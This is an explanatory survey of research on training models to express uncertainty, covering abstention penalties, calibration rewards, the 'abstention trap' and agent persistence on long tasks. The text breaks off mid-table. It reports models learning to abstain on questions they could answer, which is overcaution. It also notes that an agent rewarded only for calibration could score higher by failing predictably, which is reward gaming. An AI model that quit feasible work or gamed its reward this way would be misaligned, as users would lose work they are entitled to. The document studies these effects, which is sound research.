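# Does training models to express uncertainty reduce their persistence on long tasks?

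## What it means to express uncertainty and to persist

Language models write false statements as fluently as true ones, so a reader cannot tell from the wording alone which to trust. Developers have responded by training models to signal doubt by attaching a probability to an answer, writing "I don't know", or asking the user before acting. They have also turned these models into agents. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) defines an agent as an AI system with tools that let it act, for instance by running code or sending messages. The model picks an action, a tool carries it out, and the model uses the result to pick the next action. A run is everything the agent does on one task until it stops or something stops it. The harness is ordinary software around the model that passes it tool results and can cap or end a run.

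An agent partway through a task of several hundred steps usually has good reason to doubt that it will finish. Training that teaches a model to treat doubt as a reason to give up may make it quit long tasks early, retry less after errors and wait for instructions, but training that only improves the probabilities it states need not change how it works. No published experiment appears to have trained a model to express uncertainty and then counted its steps and retries on long tasks. Most of the evidence is therefore indirect, and interpreting it requires separating the different things that "being unsure" can mean.

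### Three targets of training

A confidence report is a stated probability that an answer is right or that a run will succeed. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara (2026) had an agent write, after each action, a number from 0 to 100 for the chance that the whole episode would end in success. The number does not replace the action, so an agent can write 15 and carry on. Hathidara notes that most earlier training methods scored confidence against the correctness of the current answer or step. This can differ from confidence in the whole episode, since an agent can be nearly certain that opening a log file is the right next move and still doubt that it will ever find the bug. Models also hedge, which means they signal doubt in words such as "probably" or "I may be wrong", but hedging gives a reader no number to compare with a success rate.

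Abstention means declining to answer or act. *Know Your Limits* (2024), a survey of the subject, treats it as a spectrum that includes partial abstention, where a model says it cannot answer and then offers a guess. This matters for persistence because full abstention usually ends the attempt, while partial abstention does not. One label can easily cover both, as in an experiment reported in *Abstention is not Refusal, But It Affects Safety of Large Language Models* (2026), which steered five models toward abstaining by adding a vector to their internal activations. Four then mostly abstained fully. Qwen 3.5 abstained in 88% of cases, but in 60% it also attempted an answer.

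For agents, the definition of expressing uncertainty has to cover actions. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) counts an agent as abstaining only if it explicitly refuses or asks for clarification. An agent that silently stops halfway does not count, nor does one that voices doubts about a critical action but carries it out anyway. The benchmark has 263 pairs of nearly identical tasks, one that the agent should carry out and one that it should decline, so an agent that refuses everything scores zero. Across 17 models, the ability to abstain was largely independent of the ability to solve tasks.

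The remaining target is caution in action, which means checking, asking or seeking approval before making a commitment. Anthropic says that it trains its Claude models to ask clarifying questions when a task is ambiguous. Matsnev (2026), in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, shows why a single confidence number is a poor guide to when an agent should ask. An agent shopping for a user may be unsure because many products look alike, or because the user wrote "find me a shirt" and gave no size. Only the missing size calls for a question. Matsnev therefore has the agent report its confidence in the action separately from its doubt about the request, and treats asking as one of the agent's possible actions. AgentAbstain classes clarification requests as abstention, but unlike a refusal, a question pauses the run, which can resume once the user replies.

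### Scoring a confidence report

An agent's reports are calibrated when its stated probabilities match its actual success rates, so that about 80 of every 100 runs it rates at 80% succeed. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* that a forecaster who always states the average success rate is perfectly calibrated. For example, an agent that solves 60 of 100 tasks and reports 60% on every one is calibrated, but its reports don't help distinguish good runs from bad ones.

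That agent lacks discrimination, the degree to which confidence separates successes from failures, regardless of how high the confidence is on average. An agent that reports 95% on every task it solves and 85% on every task it fails discriminates perfectly, even if it fails half the tasks and is therefore badly overconfident.

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, use three standard scores for these properties:

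- Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts reports into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and success rate in each bin, and averages the gaps by bin size. If an agent rates 50 runs at 90% and 35 succeed, and rates 50 others at 60% and 30 succeed, the gaps are 0.2 and 0, and the ECE is 0.1.
- AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures discrimination. It is the chance that a randomly chosen success carries higher confidence than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting half. If two successes have confidence 0.9 and 0.6 and two failures have 0.7 and 0.3, three of the four pairs are in the right order and the AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5.
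- The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where success is 1 and failure is 0. A report of 0.8 costs 0.04 if the run succeeds and 0.64 if it fails, so lower is better.

The Brier score measures both calibration and discrimination. It is a proper scoring rule, which means a forecaster gets the best expected score by stating the true probability, and this makes it attractive as a training reward. If the true chance of success is 0.7, the expected score is 0.21 for a report of 0.7, 0.25 for a report of 0.9, and 0.30 for a report of 1, where lower is better. Lin and colleagues note that ECE, by contrast, depends on how the evaluator draws the bins, and that a different choice can change which method ranks first.

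Calibration can improve without discrimination improving. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard's *Key Findings*, from the Princeton group behind the reliability study, report that calibration has improved noticeably in recent frontier models while discrimination has stagnated and in some cases worsened. Deciding whether to abandon a particular run requires discrimination, because the average success rate is the same for every run.

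Multiplying calibrated confidence reports from each step can give the wrong probability of success for a long task. In an example from Lin and colleagues, a run has two steps, and both succeed if a coin lands heads and fail if it lands tails. A report of 50% at each step is perfectly calibrated, but multiplying the two gives 25% for the run, when its true chance is 50%. If one step instead needs heads and the other needs tails, the step reports are still calibrated, but the run never succeeds. Multiplication also assumes that no later step can repair an earlier failure, which is false for agents that retry.

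### How training acts on reports and on behavior

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task, a program or a judge scores the result, and the training procedure adjusts the model so that whatever it did before a high score becomes more likely, including how long it worked and how readily it gave up. Group-based methods, of which group-relative policy optimization (GRPO) is the best known, draw several attempts at the same task and compare each one's score with the group's average. Hathidara used groups of six. If two of the six succeed, the average is one third, so each success receives a signal of +2/3 and each failure −1/3. Hathidara added a second comparison for the confidence reports, with a reward of 1 minus the squared gap between report and outcome. A step in a failed attempt earns 0.99 for a report of 10% and 0.19 for a report of 90%.

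An abstention reward scores the model's action itself, rather than a number written next to the action, as Hathidara's term does. The model receives more reward for abstaining than for a wrong answer, and the size of the penalty for error sets the confidence below which abstaining has the higher expected reward. Much of the dispute is about whether this difference between the two methods carries over to long tasks.

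### Three parts of persistence

Persistence is how far an agent carries a task on. It has three parts, which need separate counts: follow-through, retrying and initiative.

Follow-through is how much of the task an agent completes before it ends the run. *SkillHorizon* (Liu, Su and colleagues, 2026) measured it in simulated business work by counting the local goals an agent had met when it stopped and the tool calls it still had available. Task size was the number of tokens (units of text) in the tool calls and results of a successful reference run. Average completion across five models fell from 90.4% on 64,000-token tasks to 46.8% on million-token tasks. Among failed runs in which the agent chose to submit a final answer, the share that had met under a quarter of the goals with over half the tool calls unused rose from 2.4% at the smallest workload to 54.0% at the largest. These stops were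 not necessarily all mistakes, since an agent may have been stuck, but none of these agents had run out of tool calls.

Persistence can also be measured by working time. In *Long-Horizon Scaling*, Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2026) recorded who ended each run and how much of its time budget the run had used. On AutoLab, a set of 36 research-engineering tasks with budgets of 2 to 12 hours, the agent itself ended 65.6% of runs, at a median of 32% of the budget. Anthropic tracks how long its coding agent, Claude Code, works before it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by a user. The company cautions that a more capable model may do the same work faster, so a shorter working time doesn't necessarily indicate less persistence.

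Retrying is harder to count, because the right response depends on the error. *Same Error, Different Recovery* (Woo, Conde and Reviriego, 2026) gives three cases. The agent should resend the same request when a server is briefly unavailable, correct the request when an edit fails because a field is empty, and stop and tell the user when a service requires an access token the agent lacks. In the paper's tests, five of six open models repeated the call after a temporary error in at most 37% of cases, and one of those five never did. *LiveClawBench* (2026), a benchmark of assistant tasks, has a measure that would miss this failure, because it counts the share of calls after an error in which the agent changed the arguments or switched tools. It treats an exact repeat the same as giving up, so an agent that sensibly retries a dropped connection scores badly.

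One way around the problem is to measure whether the agent eventually corrects the part that failed. SkillHorizon (Liu et al.) found that agents recovered from 84.4% of failures within three further checks at the smallest workload and from 69.6% at the largest. Extending the limit to seven checks raised both figures by only about three and a half percentage points.

Initiative is acting without being prompted. *ProactBench* (2026) tests it in conversation, using 198 dialogues with 624 points where a model could pick up on something the user has implied but not requested. On long tasks, the natural way to measure initiative is to count the checks and repairs an agent makes without being asked, and the decisions it hands back to the user. A model's score in conversation is only a rough guide to those counts.

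The success rate, which most benchmarks report first, is not a reliable measure of persistence. At SkillHorizon's largest workload, GPT-5.6 Sol met 85.8% of the local goals in the finance environment but completed none of the tasks, so it had the same success rate as an agent that quits at the first step. In the AutoLab runs, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 typically stopped after 21% of the budget. Zheng and colleagues rank them sixth and seventh of seven models by points gained per unit of allotted time, but first and second by points gained per unit of time worked. Agents that stop for different reasons can also have similar success rates. In *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (2026), a study of search agents, one model answered almost every question regardless of the evidence it had found, and its success rate was close to the rate it reached under an enforced stopping rule.

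More persistence can lower success. *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training* (2026) compares versions of a command-line agent trained with different horizon lengths. On one text-editor task, the version with an 8K horizon succeeded in 5 of 8 attempts and took 13.0 rounds per run, while the 16K version succeeded in 3 of 8 and took 23.1. Eight attempts are too few to establish a difference in success, but failures on a web-scraping task show how persistence can hurt. The agent often had a working script, noticed a small formatting flaw, and then either repeated the same correction or broke the script. This is over-persistence, which means continuing after further work is no longer worthwhile or no longer permitted. Premature stopping, which means ending a run while further work is still worthwhile, can also lower the success rate.

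### Why doubt does not settle when to stop

A small calculation separates doubt from the decision to stop. Suppose that a solved task is worth 100 and each attempt costs 2. The task has a 50% chance of being solvable at all. If it is solvable, each attempt succeeds 20% of the time, independently of the others. Every failure is then some evidence that the task is unsolvable, and by Bayes' rule the chance that it is solvable after n failures is

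0.8ⁿ / (1 + 0.8ⁿ).

The next attempt succeeds with a fifth of that probability, and its expected worth is 100 times the result.

| Failures so far | Chance the task is solvable | Chance the next attempt succeeds | Worth of the next attempt | Right decision at a cost of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0% | 10.0% | 10.00 | continue |
| 3 | 33.9% | 6.8% | 6.77 | continue |
| 6 | 20.8% | 4.2% | 4.15 | continue |
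| 9 | 11.8% | 2.4% | 2.37 | continue |
| 10 | 9.7% | 1.9% | 1.94 | stop |

After nine failures, an honest agent would put the chance that the task is solvable at about 12%, and should make a tenth attempt. If that fails too, it should stop. The agent only needs to consider the next attempt, because each failure lowers the expected value of trying again, so once one attempt isn't worth making, no later one will be. Zheng and colleagues prove a similar result for agents that repeatedly submit work for grading.

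The percentages in the table are confidence reports. The comparison of 2.37 with 2 is a stopping rule, which is a learned or imposed rule that decides whether a run continues. An agent can report its confidence perfectly and still have a poor stopping rule. If it gave up as soon as the task seemed more likely unsolvable than solvable, it would stop after one failure and earn 8 on average. Following the table earns about 30. An agent with the same beliefs that allowed itself 50 attempts would lose about 5. The right stopping point also depends on the prize and the cost of an attempt, even when the agent's beliefs are the same. If the prize were 1,000, the agent should continue until it had failed 21 times, when the chance that the task is solvable is under 1%. If the prize were still 100 but an attempt cost 3, it should stop after eight failures, when that chance is 14%.

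Researchers can also separate a model's reported uncertainty from its stopping rule in an experiment. *Agentic Self-Awareness* (2026) describes a probe that elicits the probability that completing a task is warranted, without passing the answer to the agent's stopping rule. A good score on such a probe shows what a model can state about a task, but not whether that information affects its work.

### Confidence in an answer and the value of more work

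In the example, a failed attempt produces nothing usable. Real runs usually produce a draft, and the chance that the draft is right is separate from the chance that more work would improve it. For example, an agent that is 60% sure of a bug fix should continue if it has a test suite it has not yet run, because a few more steps may well expose any fault. With the same 60% confidence, it should ask for clarification if its doubt comes from an ambiguity in the request, because more testing will not resolve that.

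Lin and colleagues argue that, when deciding whether to intervene in a run, its chance of failing matters less than the gain from intervening now compared with letting the agent continue, which they call the intervention advantage. Recorded runs suggest that continuing often helps. *When to Intervene?* (2026) found that of 201 errors agents made on web tasks, 66 (32.8%) resolved as the agent kept working without outside help. For each of three models compared on shared tasks, the median recovery took two steps. The other two thirds of the web errors did not resolve this way, so an error is a bad sign for a run, but an agent that quit at every error would also quit runs that were about to recover.

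A poor result so far can be a reason to continue. Zheng and colleagues compared sibling runs, meaning runs by the same model on the same task, at the same elapsed time. The longer a run had gone without improving, the lower its chance of improving in the next step. The size of the next improvement depended instead on the run's headroom, which is how far its best score was below a reference level for the task, such as what other runs had reached. A run 10 points behind its siblings gained 2.4 more points than they did over the next tenth of the budget on AutoLab, and 3.0 more on FrontierSWE, a software-engineering benchmark. When a run ended early, siblings with similar scores that were still working at that moment gained a further 4.8 points on AutoLab and 7.2 on FrontierSWE by the deadline. The researchers did not make any stopped agent continue, so the runs that went on may have differed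 in ways the scores did not capture, though closer matching on AutoLab still gave gains of 4.7 to 8.4 points.

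## The view that rewarding "I don't know" teaches models to quit

The most direct reason to expect uncertainty training to shorten an agent's work is that one common form of it, the abstention reward, rewards giving up more than being wrong. A model trained this way becomes more likely to abstain when it is likely to be wrong, and an agent on a long task is likely to be wrong much of the time. If the habit carries over from single questions to long tasks, the agent will abandon work it could have finished. Researchers have documented the habit on single questions, including cases where a model stopped answering questions it could get right more than 90% of the time, but extending this result to long tasks is an inference.

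### A price on wrong answers

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) point out that most benchmarks give 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, so a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than "I don't know". Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined scored this way, with no credit for abstaining. They therefore proposed subtracting points for errors and stating the penalty in the question, as some national exams do. For example, a question might include the instruction to answer only if more than 90% confident, because a mistake loses 9 points.

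Kalai and colleagues proposed this for evaluations and not as a training reward. They did want it in mainstream tests, and they named SWE-bench, which scores software patches, as a candidate. Other researchers have since used the same scoring rule to train models. The model receives +1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −λ for an error. If its answer has a probability p of being right, the expected reward for answering is

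p − λ(1 − p) = (1 + λ)p − λ.

The expected reward for answering is above zero, the reward for abstaining, only when p is greater than λ/(1 + λ). With λ = 1 the threshold is 1/2, so the model should answer whenever it is more likely right than wrong. With λ = 10 the threshold is 10/11, or about 91%. If a model is 80% sure of an answer, the expected reward for giving it is +0.6 when λ = 1 and −1.2 when λ = 10.

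If a developer scored whole runs this way and gave 0 to any abandoned run, then at λ = 10 an agent with an 80% chance of success and no way to improve it would do better to quit. Few long tasks start with a chance of success above the 91% threshold. In the earlier example of repeated attempts, the agent was right to try a tenth time with a 2.4% chance of succeeding. An agent that applied the 91% threshold to each attempt would never have made the first.

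### Models that learned to give up

Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, trained models with this reward and called the method Reinforced Hesitation. They turned to training because prompts had little effect. They gave 11 models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, 1,273 medical exam questions with "I don't know" as an option. No model chose it, even when the prompt set the penalty for an error at 100 points.

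Their main experiment used Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, and 80,000 logic puzzles about knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie. About a third were hard. The researchers trained a separate copy of the model for each of six values of the penalty λ. With λ = 0, the model almost never abstained and got about 15% of puzzles wrong. With λ between 1 and 5, errors fell to around 2%, and the models abstained on 5–10% of easy puzzles and 60–95% of hard ones.

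Larger penalties had stronger effects. At λ = 10, the model abstained on 97% of easy puzzles by about the 80th update (one adjustment of its weights after a batch of attempts). By update 300, abstention on easy puzzles had fallen back to 10%, while abstention on hard puzzles stayed above 95%. At λ = 20, the model eventually abstained on every puzzle.

The researchers repeated the experiment with Qwen3.5-4B on the two hardest levels of MATH, a set of competition problems. They tested each model on 2,538 problems, with 16 attempts at each. For the problems on which a model abstained in at least half of its attempts, they also checked how often the λ = 0 model answered correctly.

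| λ | Threshold | Correct | Abstained | Wrong | Problems mostly abandoned | λ = 0 model's success on those problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 88.48% | 0.08% | 11.44% | – | – |
| 1 | 50.0% | 87.61% | 6.13% | 6.25% | 154 | 33.6% |
| 2 | 66.7% | 85.78% | 8.16% | 6.05% | 200 | 41.4% |
| 5 | 83.3% | 81.81% | 12.96% | 5.23% | 321 | 54.8% |
| 10 | 90.9% | 62.85% | 34.39% | 2.75% | 878 | 75.2% |

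Raising λ, the penalty for a wrong answer, from 0 to 10 cut errors from 11.4% to 2.75%, but the model also abstained on 34% of attempts. Most of the loss in correct answers came between λ = 5 and λ = 10, where errors fell by 2.5 percentage points and correct answers fell by 19. The λ = 10 model mostly abandoned 878 problems that the model trained without a penalty got right three times in four. At λ = 10, one error cancels ten correct answers, so the model increased its total reward by giving up about eight correct answers for each error it avoided.

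The models' written reasoning shows some of this quitting. The λ = 0 model solved one of the puzzles on every attempt, while the λ = 10 model abstained on 72% of attempts. In the example that Mohamadi and colleagues print, the λ = 10 model follows the same path as the λ = 0 model, rules out its first assumption and starts on the second. It then writes that the puzzle is getting complicated and gives up, one step short of the solution. On two other puzzles, the λ = 0 model succeeded more than 85% of the time and the λ = 10 model abstained every time. Of 44 abstentions that the researchers classified, 59% mentioned time or effort ("This is taking too long") and 14% mentioned a contradiction in the reasoning. The researchers suggest that the penalty changes "the point at which continued search is judged worthwhile", which is a claim about persistence, but only within a single response.

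The experiment's design explains some of this. The prompt instructed the model to write "I don't know" if it could not reach a clear answer within 4,000 tokens. A response that ran past 4,096 tokens counted as wrong and lost a further λ/2 points, so at λ = 10 it scored −15, compared with 0 for "I don't know". Before training, about 90% of responses to hard puzzles ran over the limit. The scoring therefore favored stopping early for a reason unrelated to doubt about the answer.

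A model benefits more from abstaining when it is weak at the task. The researchers also trained Qwen3-1.7B on medical multiple-choice questions, where the λ = 10 version abstained 99.6% of the time. None of the medical models was right on more than 87% of the questions it answered, so none met the 91% threshold. Abstaining on nearly everything was therefore close to the best available policy.

Developers cannot rely on a prompt to reverse such training. Mohamadi and colleagues trained another model on MATH, varying the penalty from 0 to 10 and stating it in each prompt. Changing the stated penalty moved this model's abstention rate by only 8 percentage points, while the rates of the separately trained models differed by 34 points.

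### The abstention trap

Even a mild penalty can lead models to abstain on a large share of questions. Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *KARL*, trained Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B on 19,200 factual questions from the NaturalQuestions dataset. With the reward set at λ = 1, abstention rose quickly in the first updates and accuracy fell. In the worst case, with a batch size of 64, the model soon abstained on every question and stopped learning.

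Gao and colleagues call this the abstention trap and trace it to the way group-based training compares attempts. In their experiments, the model made eight attempts at each question, with a reward of −1 for a wrong answer and 0 for an abstention. If six attempts are wrong and two are abstentions, the average reward is −0.75. Each abstention is then 0.75 above the average and each error 0.25 below it, so the update makes abstaining more likely. The same happens in every group that contains errors and abstentions but no correct answer. Early in training, most of the groups that influenced abstention were of this kind.

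Training can reinforce a correct answer only if at least one of the eight attempts produces it, and as the model abstains more often, fewer attempts contain an answer. When all eight abstain, every reward equals the average, so those attempts provide no training signal.

Training runs that did not collapse completely still lost correct answers. Before training, Llama answered 38.7% of the test questions correctly. Training with a plain reward of 1 for correct answers and 0 for everything else raised that to 56.3%. Training with the abstention reward instead lowered it to 34.9%, and Llama abstained on 53.6% of the questions. Qwen answered 37.0% correctly after training with the plain reward and 11.9% after training with the abstention reward. But both models made far fewer errors with the abstention reward. Llama's error rate was 11.5%, compared with 43.7% with the plain reward.

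The habit also spread, though unevenly, to kinds of tasks that were not part of the training. The Llama model was trained with the abstention reward only on factual questions. On BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning problems, it then abstained 28.1% of the time, up from 2.1% before training, and its accuracy fell from 64.3% to 53.4%. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, it abstained only 3.0% of the time and its accuracy did not fall.

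Rewarding abstention doesn't have to teach models to quit. Gao and colleagues' method, KARL, bases the reward for abstaining on whether the model could have answered. If any of the model's eight attempts at a question is correct, abstaining gets the same penalty as an error. If none is, abstaining earns +1. To get the model past the early updates, the first stage of training uses the plain reward on half of the questions. Llama trained this way got 42.7% of questions right, abstained on 40.6% and was wrong on 16.7%.

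This solution depends on making enough attempts to find a success. With four attempts per question instead of eight, the method treated more solvable questions as unsolvable, and correct answers fell to 32.2%. Long tasks would make the problem worse. If an agent completed a task once in 30 runs, 76% of groups of eight runs would contain no success, and in those groups KARL would reward quitting.

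### How hard questions can silence easy ones

As a safeguard in reinforcement learning, developers often penalize a model for moving away from its starting version. The penalty is based on Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. If a model that used to answer nearly everything begins to abstain on everything, the penalty should pull it back, but Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026) prove in *Abstention as an Action* that it becomes ineffective in this situation.

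They treat the choice between answering and abstaining as a gate. A number v sets the probability of answering, σ(v) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵛ), which is one half when v = 0 and approaches zero as v falls. Let v₀ be the starting value of v, q the chance that the model's answer is right, and β the weight of the anchor. For a single question with its own gate, training pushes v by

σ′(v) × [(1 + λ)q − λ − β(v − v₀)].

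The first part of the bracket, (1 + λ)q − λ, is the expected reward for answering. It pushes v down when q is below the threshold and up when q is above it. The last part is the anchor, which pulls v back toward v₀ more strongly the further v has moved. Both are multiplied by σ′(v), which equals the probability of answering times the probability of abstaining. That product is 0.25 when the model answers half the time, about 0.01 when it answers 1% of the time, and about 0.0001 when it answers 0.01% of the time. As a model approaches total abstention, the reward signal and the anchor's pull therefore both shrink toward zero, so the model stays where it is.

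The anchor doesn't penalize total abstention heavily either. For a model that starts by answering 88% of questions, the KL divergence at total abstention is ln(1/0.12), or about 2.1. Che and colleagues put typical anchor weights between 0.001 and 0.05, so the penalty is at most about 0.1 points.

This explains why a model that has stopped answering does not start again, but not why it would stop answering questions it knows. In the class of models that Che and colleagues analyze, that collapse occurs only if three conditions hold together. First, answering everything must lose points on average, which happens when the average chance of being right is below λ/(1 + λ). Second, different questions must share the part of the model that sets the gate, and its output must be bounded, so that an update on one question also changes the gate for others. Third, the model must itself abstain during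 training, rather than having developers apply a cutoff to its stated confidence afterward. With a separate gate for each question, for instance, the model settles close to the ideal threshold.

A mix of hard and easy questions shows how the conditions combine. With λ = 4.5, the threshold is 82%. Suppose 80% of the questions are hard, with a 25% chance of a correct answer, and the rest are easy, with a 95% chance. On average, answering a hard question loses 3.13 points and answering an easy one earns 0.73, so a model that answers everything loses about 2.36 points per question. The easy questions offset only a little of the loss from the hard ones, so the pressure to abstain is much stronger than the pressure to answer. Because the same gate controls both kinds of question, the model stops answering the easy ones too. Meanwhile, the average reward rises from −2.36 toward 0, so the curve that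 engineers usually watch appears to show progress.

Che and colleagues then reproduced the collapse in Qwen2.5-1.5B, using a similar mixture of factual questions and the same penalty. The model had to begin each response with a marker for either answering or refusing, and a refusal ended the response. The researchers tracked 500 easy questions that they had kept out of training. In each of three training runs, the median probability of answering them fell from 1.000 to at most 0.008 within ten updates, and to at most 0.00002 by update 8,000. The model had not lost the ability to answer these questions, since it got 94–97% of them right throughout training when forced to answer.

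The researchers identified the cause by repeating each training run without the reward signal from the hard questions, leaving everything else the same. The median probability of answering the easy questions then stayed at 1.000. At the end of training, the strength of the reward's push on the weights was 108 in the control and 0 in the collapsed model, where the anchor's push was also practically zero.

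GRPO, the group-based method introduced earlier, can distort the penalty in the other direction. It divides each attempt's score by the spread of rewards within the group. When abstention is so common that a group contains at most one answer, this division cancels out λ, so a wrong answer counts the same whether the penalty is 1 or 9. The effective threshold moves to 50%, and a model trained with λ = 4.5 learns to answer questions it has a 50% to 82% chance of getting right, where the intended reward favors abstaining. How often a model gives up can therefore depend on the training algorithm as well as the penalty. Che and colleagues recommend that models answer every question in training and report a confidence, with the threshold applied only in deployment.

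### Selective quitting and recovery

The best reply to these findings is that moderate penalties can teach a model to abstain selectively. On MATH, the λ = 1 model made just over half as many errors as the λ = 0 model, while its share of correct answers was less than one percentage point lower. The problems it mostly gave up on were also harder than average. The λ = 0 model got only 33.6% of them right, compared with 88.5% of all the problems.

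But the same penalty, λ = 1, led to collapse in the KARL experiments. The difference probably comes from how often the model succeeds at the task. Answering everything loses points when λ is greater than the ratio of right answers to wrong ones. For a model that gets 88.5% of problems right, as the λ = 0 model did on MATH, that ratio is 7.7, which fits the sharp rise in abstention between λ = 5 and λ = 10. For a model that gets 38.7% right, like untrained Llama on factual questions, the ratio is about 0.6, so answering everything loses points even at λ = 1.

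Che and colleagues calculated the ratio for four models on a 2025 leaderboard of factual knowledge and found values from 0.73 to 1.17. They conclude that no single penalty is safe for training all models. For an agent that completes one long task in five, the ratio is 0.25.

Some models recover without help. The λ = 10 puzzle model returned to answering easy puzzles within about 220 updates of its worst point. Che and colleagues saw a much slower recovery in a single training run with the larger Qwen2.5-7B. The model's median probability of answering easy questions collapsed within ten updates and stayed near 0.0001 for roughly 6,000 more. It began to recover between updates 6,310 and 7,943, and the median eventually returned to 1.0. The mean reached only 0.65, so the model still abstained on a substantial share of questions it could answer. None of the 1.5B training runs recovered within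 8,000 updates. Mohamadi and colleagues trained on puzzles for 312 updates and chose their MATH models from the first 150, so a recovery this late would have come long after they stopped.

Software around the model can also undo many abstentions by asking again. When the λ = 1 puzzle model said "I don't know", Mohamadi and colleagues repeated the question up to 64 times and kept the first answer it gave. Accuracy rose from 77.5% to 92.5% and abstention fell from 19.5% to 0.5%. The remaining responses, which were wrong or unusable, rose from 3% to 7%. On MATH, accuracy rose less, from 87.6% to 90.3% with up to 16 tries, at an average of 1.43 queries per problem. Many of the abstentions therefore depended on the line of reasoning the model happened to take, and it could answer on a fresh attempt.

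A harness could similarly restart an agent that gives up. But retrying a puzzle uses a few thousand tokens, while retrying a long task may repeat hours of work unless the harness has saved the agent's progress.

### From a refused question to an abandoned run

All of these experiments concern single questions, and none of the papers claims that abstention rewards make models quit long tasks early. The argument that they would depends on how closely long tasks match the conditions for collapse. Agents often fail at long tasks, so the success rate in a training set of long tasks could easily fall below the threshold. The same weights are used on every task, so training a model to quit hopeless tasks could also make it quit feasible ones. An agent can also quit at any step, so even a small chance of quitting at each one adds up. If that chance is 1%, only 13% of runs will last 200 steps.

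Another argument is that abstention rewards should make an agent work longer, because the basic reward penalizes errors but not effort. Suppose that λ = 10 and an agent is 60% sure that its software patch is correct. Submitting the patch now has an expected reward of −3.4, and quitting has a reward of 0. If the agent first runs a test that reveals whether the patch works, it can submit if the patch passes and abstain otherwise, which raises the expected reward to 0.6. If steps carry no penalty, gathering more evidence can never lower the expected reward, because the agent can still abstain afterward, so an ideal agent would give up only when it had nothing useful left to try.

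Real training differs from this ideal in two ways. Taking more steps usually has a downside, and the length limit in the puzzle experiment shows how a cap on work can make quitting early earn more reward. Models also don't always learn the policy with the highest expected reward. The 1.5B model, for example, abandoned questions that it could answer 94–97% of the time.

The collapse may work differently in agents. In the experiments by Che and colleagues, the model chose whether to answer at the first token, before working on the question. They did not test refusals that can come at any point in a response. An agent usually decides to quit after it has read files, run tests and seen errors, and that evidence could help it tell feasible tasks from hopeless ones. Experiments with multi-step search agents are closer to this situation.

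## The view that confidence can be trained without changing the work

An agent reports its confidence in addition to acting, so training it to report more accurately need not make it give up sooner. In several experiments, such training made the reports much more accurate while success rates stayed level or rose.

However, this depends on the reward. If developers reward calibration alone, an agent can score higher by failing predictably than by working toward an uncertain success. The agent experiments measured success rather than steps or retries. Direct measurements of effort come from tests on single questions, where models wrote more after confidence training.

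### Rewarding the answer and the report together

*Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) introduced reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR), whose reward the later experiments extend. The model reasons about a question, answers it, analyzes what could be wrong with the answer, and then states its confidence between 0 and 1. Its reward is 1 for a correct answer or 0 for a wrong one, minus the Brier score of the stated confidence. A correct answer receives 0.99 at a confidence of 0.9 and 0.36 at 0.2. A wrong answer receives −0.81 at 0.9 and −0.04 at 0.2.

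If the answer has a probability p of being right, the expected reward is

p − [p(1 − c)² + (1 − p)c²].

The expected reward is highest when the stated confidence c equals p, the answer's chance of being right, and it then equals p². Because p² rises with p, the model does best by giving the answer most likely to be right and reporting its true chance. Damani and colleagues prove that other proper scoring rules also work, as long as the score is bounded and the reward for a correct answer is large enough. The logarithmic score is unbounded, so a model trained with it can earn more from an answer that is certainly wrong than from one with a small chance of being right.

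The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B with RLCR and, for comparison, with a reward for correctness alone. They used 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which requires combining facts from several paragraphs. In two thirds of the questions, they removed one or both of the paragraphs that held the answer, which gave the model good reason for doubt. On HotpotQA, RLCR gave an ECE of 0.03 and accuracy of 62.1%, compared with 0.37 and 63.0% for the correctness-only reward. In a separate experiment on mathematics, RLCR gave an ECE of 0.10 and accuracy of 72.7%, compared with 0.26 and 72.9%. On six sets of questions unlike those in HotpotQA, RLCR averaged slightly higher accuracy, 56.2% compared with 53.9%.

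One variant did lose accuracy. Before the mathematics training, the researchers fine-tuned a copy of the model on 500 examples with written analyses of uncertainty. This copy had the best calibration, but it got 43.8% right on questions outside mathematics, against 50.9% for the model that skipped this step. Damani and colleagues suspect that the fine-tuning erased older skills, which would make the loss a side effect of how they taught the model to discuss uncertainty.

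Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) prove in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* that averaging abstention rewards over many thresholds produces a reward for confidence reports. Weighting each threshold t by 2(1 − t) produces exactly the RLCR reward. Reporting 70% confidence is then equivalent to answering under every threshold below 70% and abstaining under every threshold above it.

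The model answers every question during training, so it never acts on that promise. This removes the cause of the collapse described in the previous section, where a model that stopped answering also stopped receiving a training signal. Che and colleagues show that the push on a reported confidence c is 2(p − c), where p is the true chance of being correct, so the push depends only on the gap between the two. A model that reports 0% on everything is still pushed to raise its confidence on every question it sometimes gets right.

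### An agent that learned to predict its own failure

Hathidara applied the idea to whole runs instead of answers, having the agent rate its chance of success after every action. In the main experiment, Hathidara trained a Qwen2.5-7B agent in ALFWorld, a simulated household that an agent explores through text commands. Training ran for 120 rounds, each with six attempts at four tasks. The reward gave equal weight to success and to the accuracy of the ratings.

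Hathidara tested four versions of the confidence reward. Two used the ordinary Brier score, and two used a balanced form that gave successes and failures equal total weight within each group of attempts. Each version had a small extra term that either kept reports near the middle of the scale or rewarded reports that differed from the group's average. A control agent received the same rewards for succeeding and for formatting its reports correctly, but no reward for their accuracy.

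| Agent | Success rate | ECE, all steps | Mean confidence | AUROC, first three steps |
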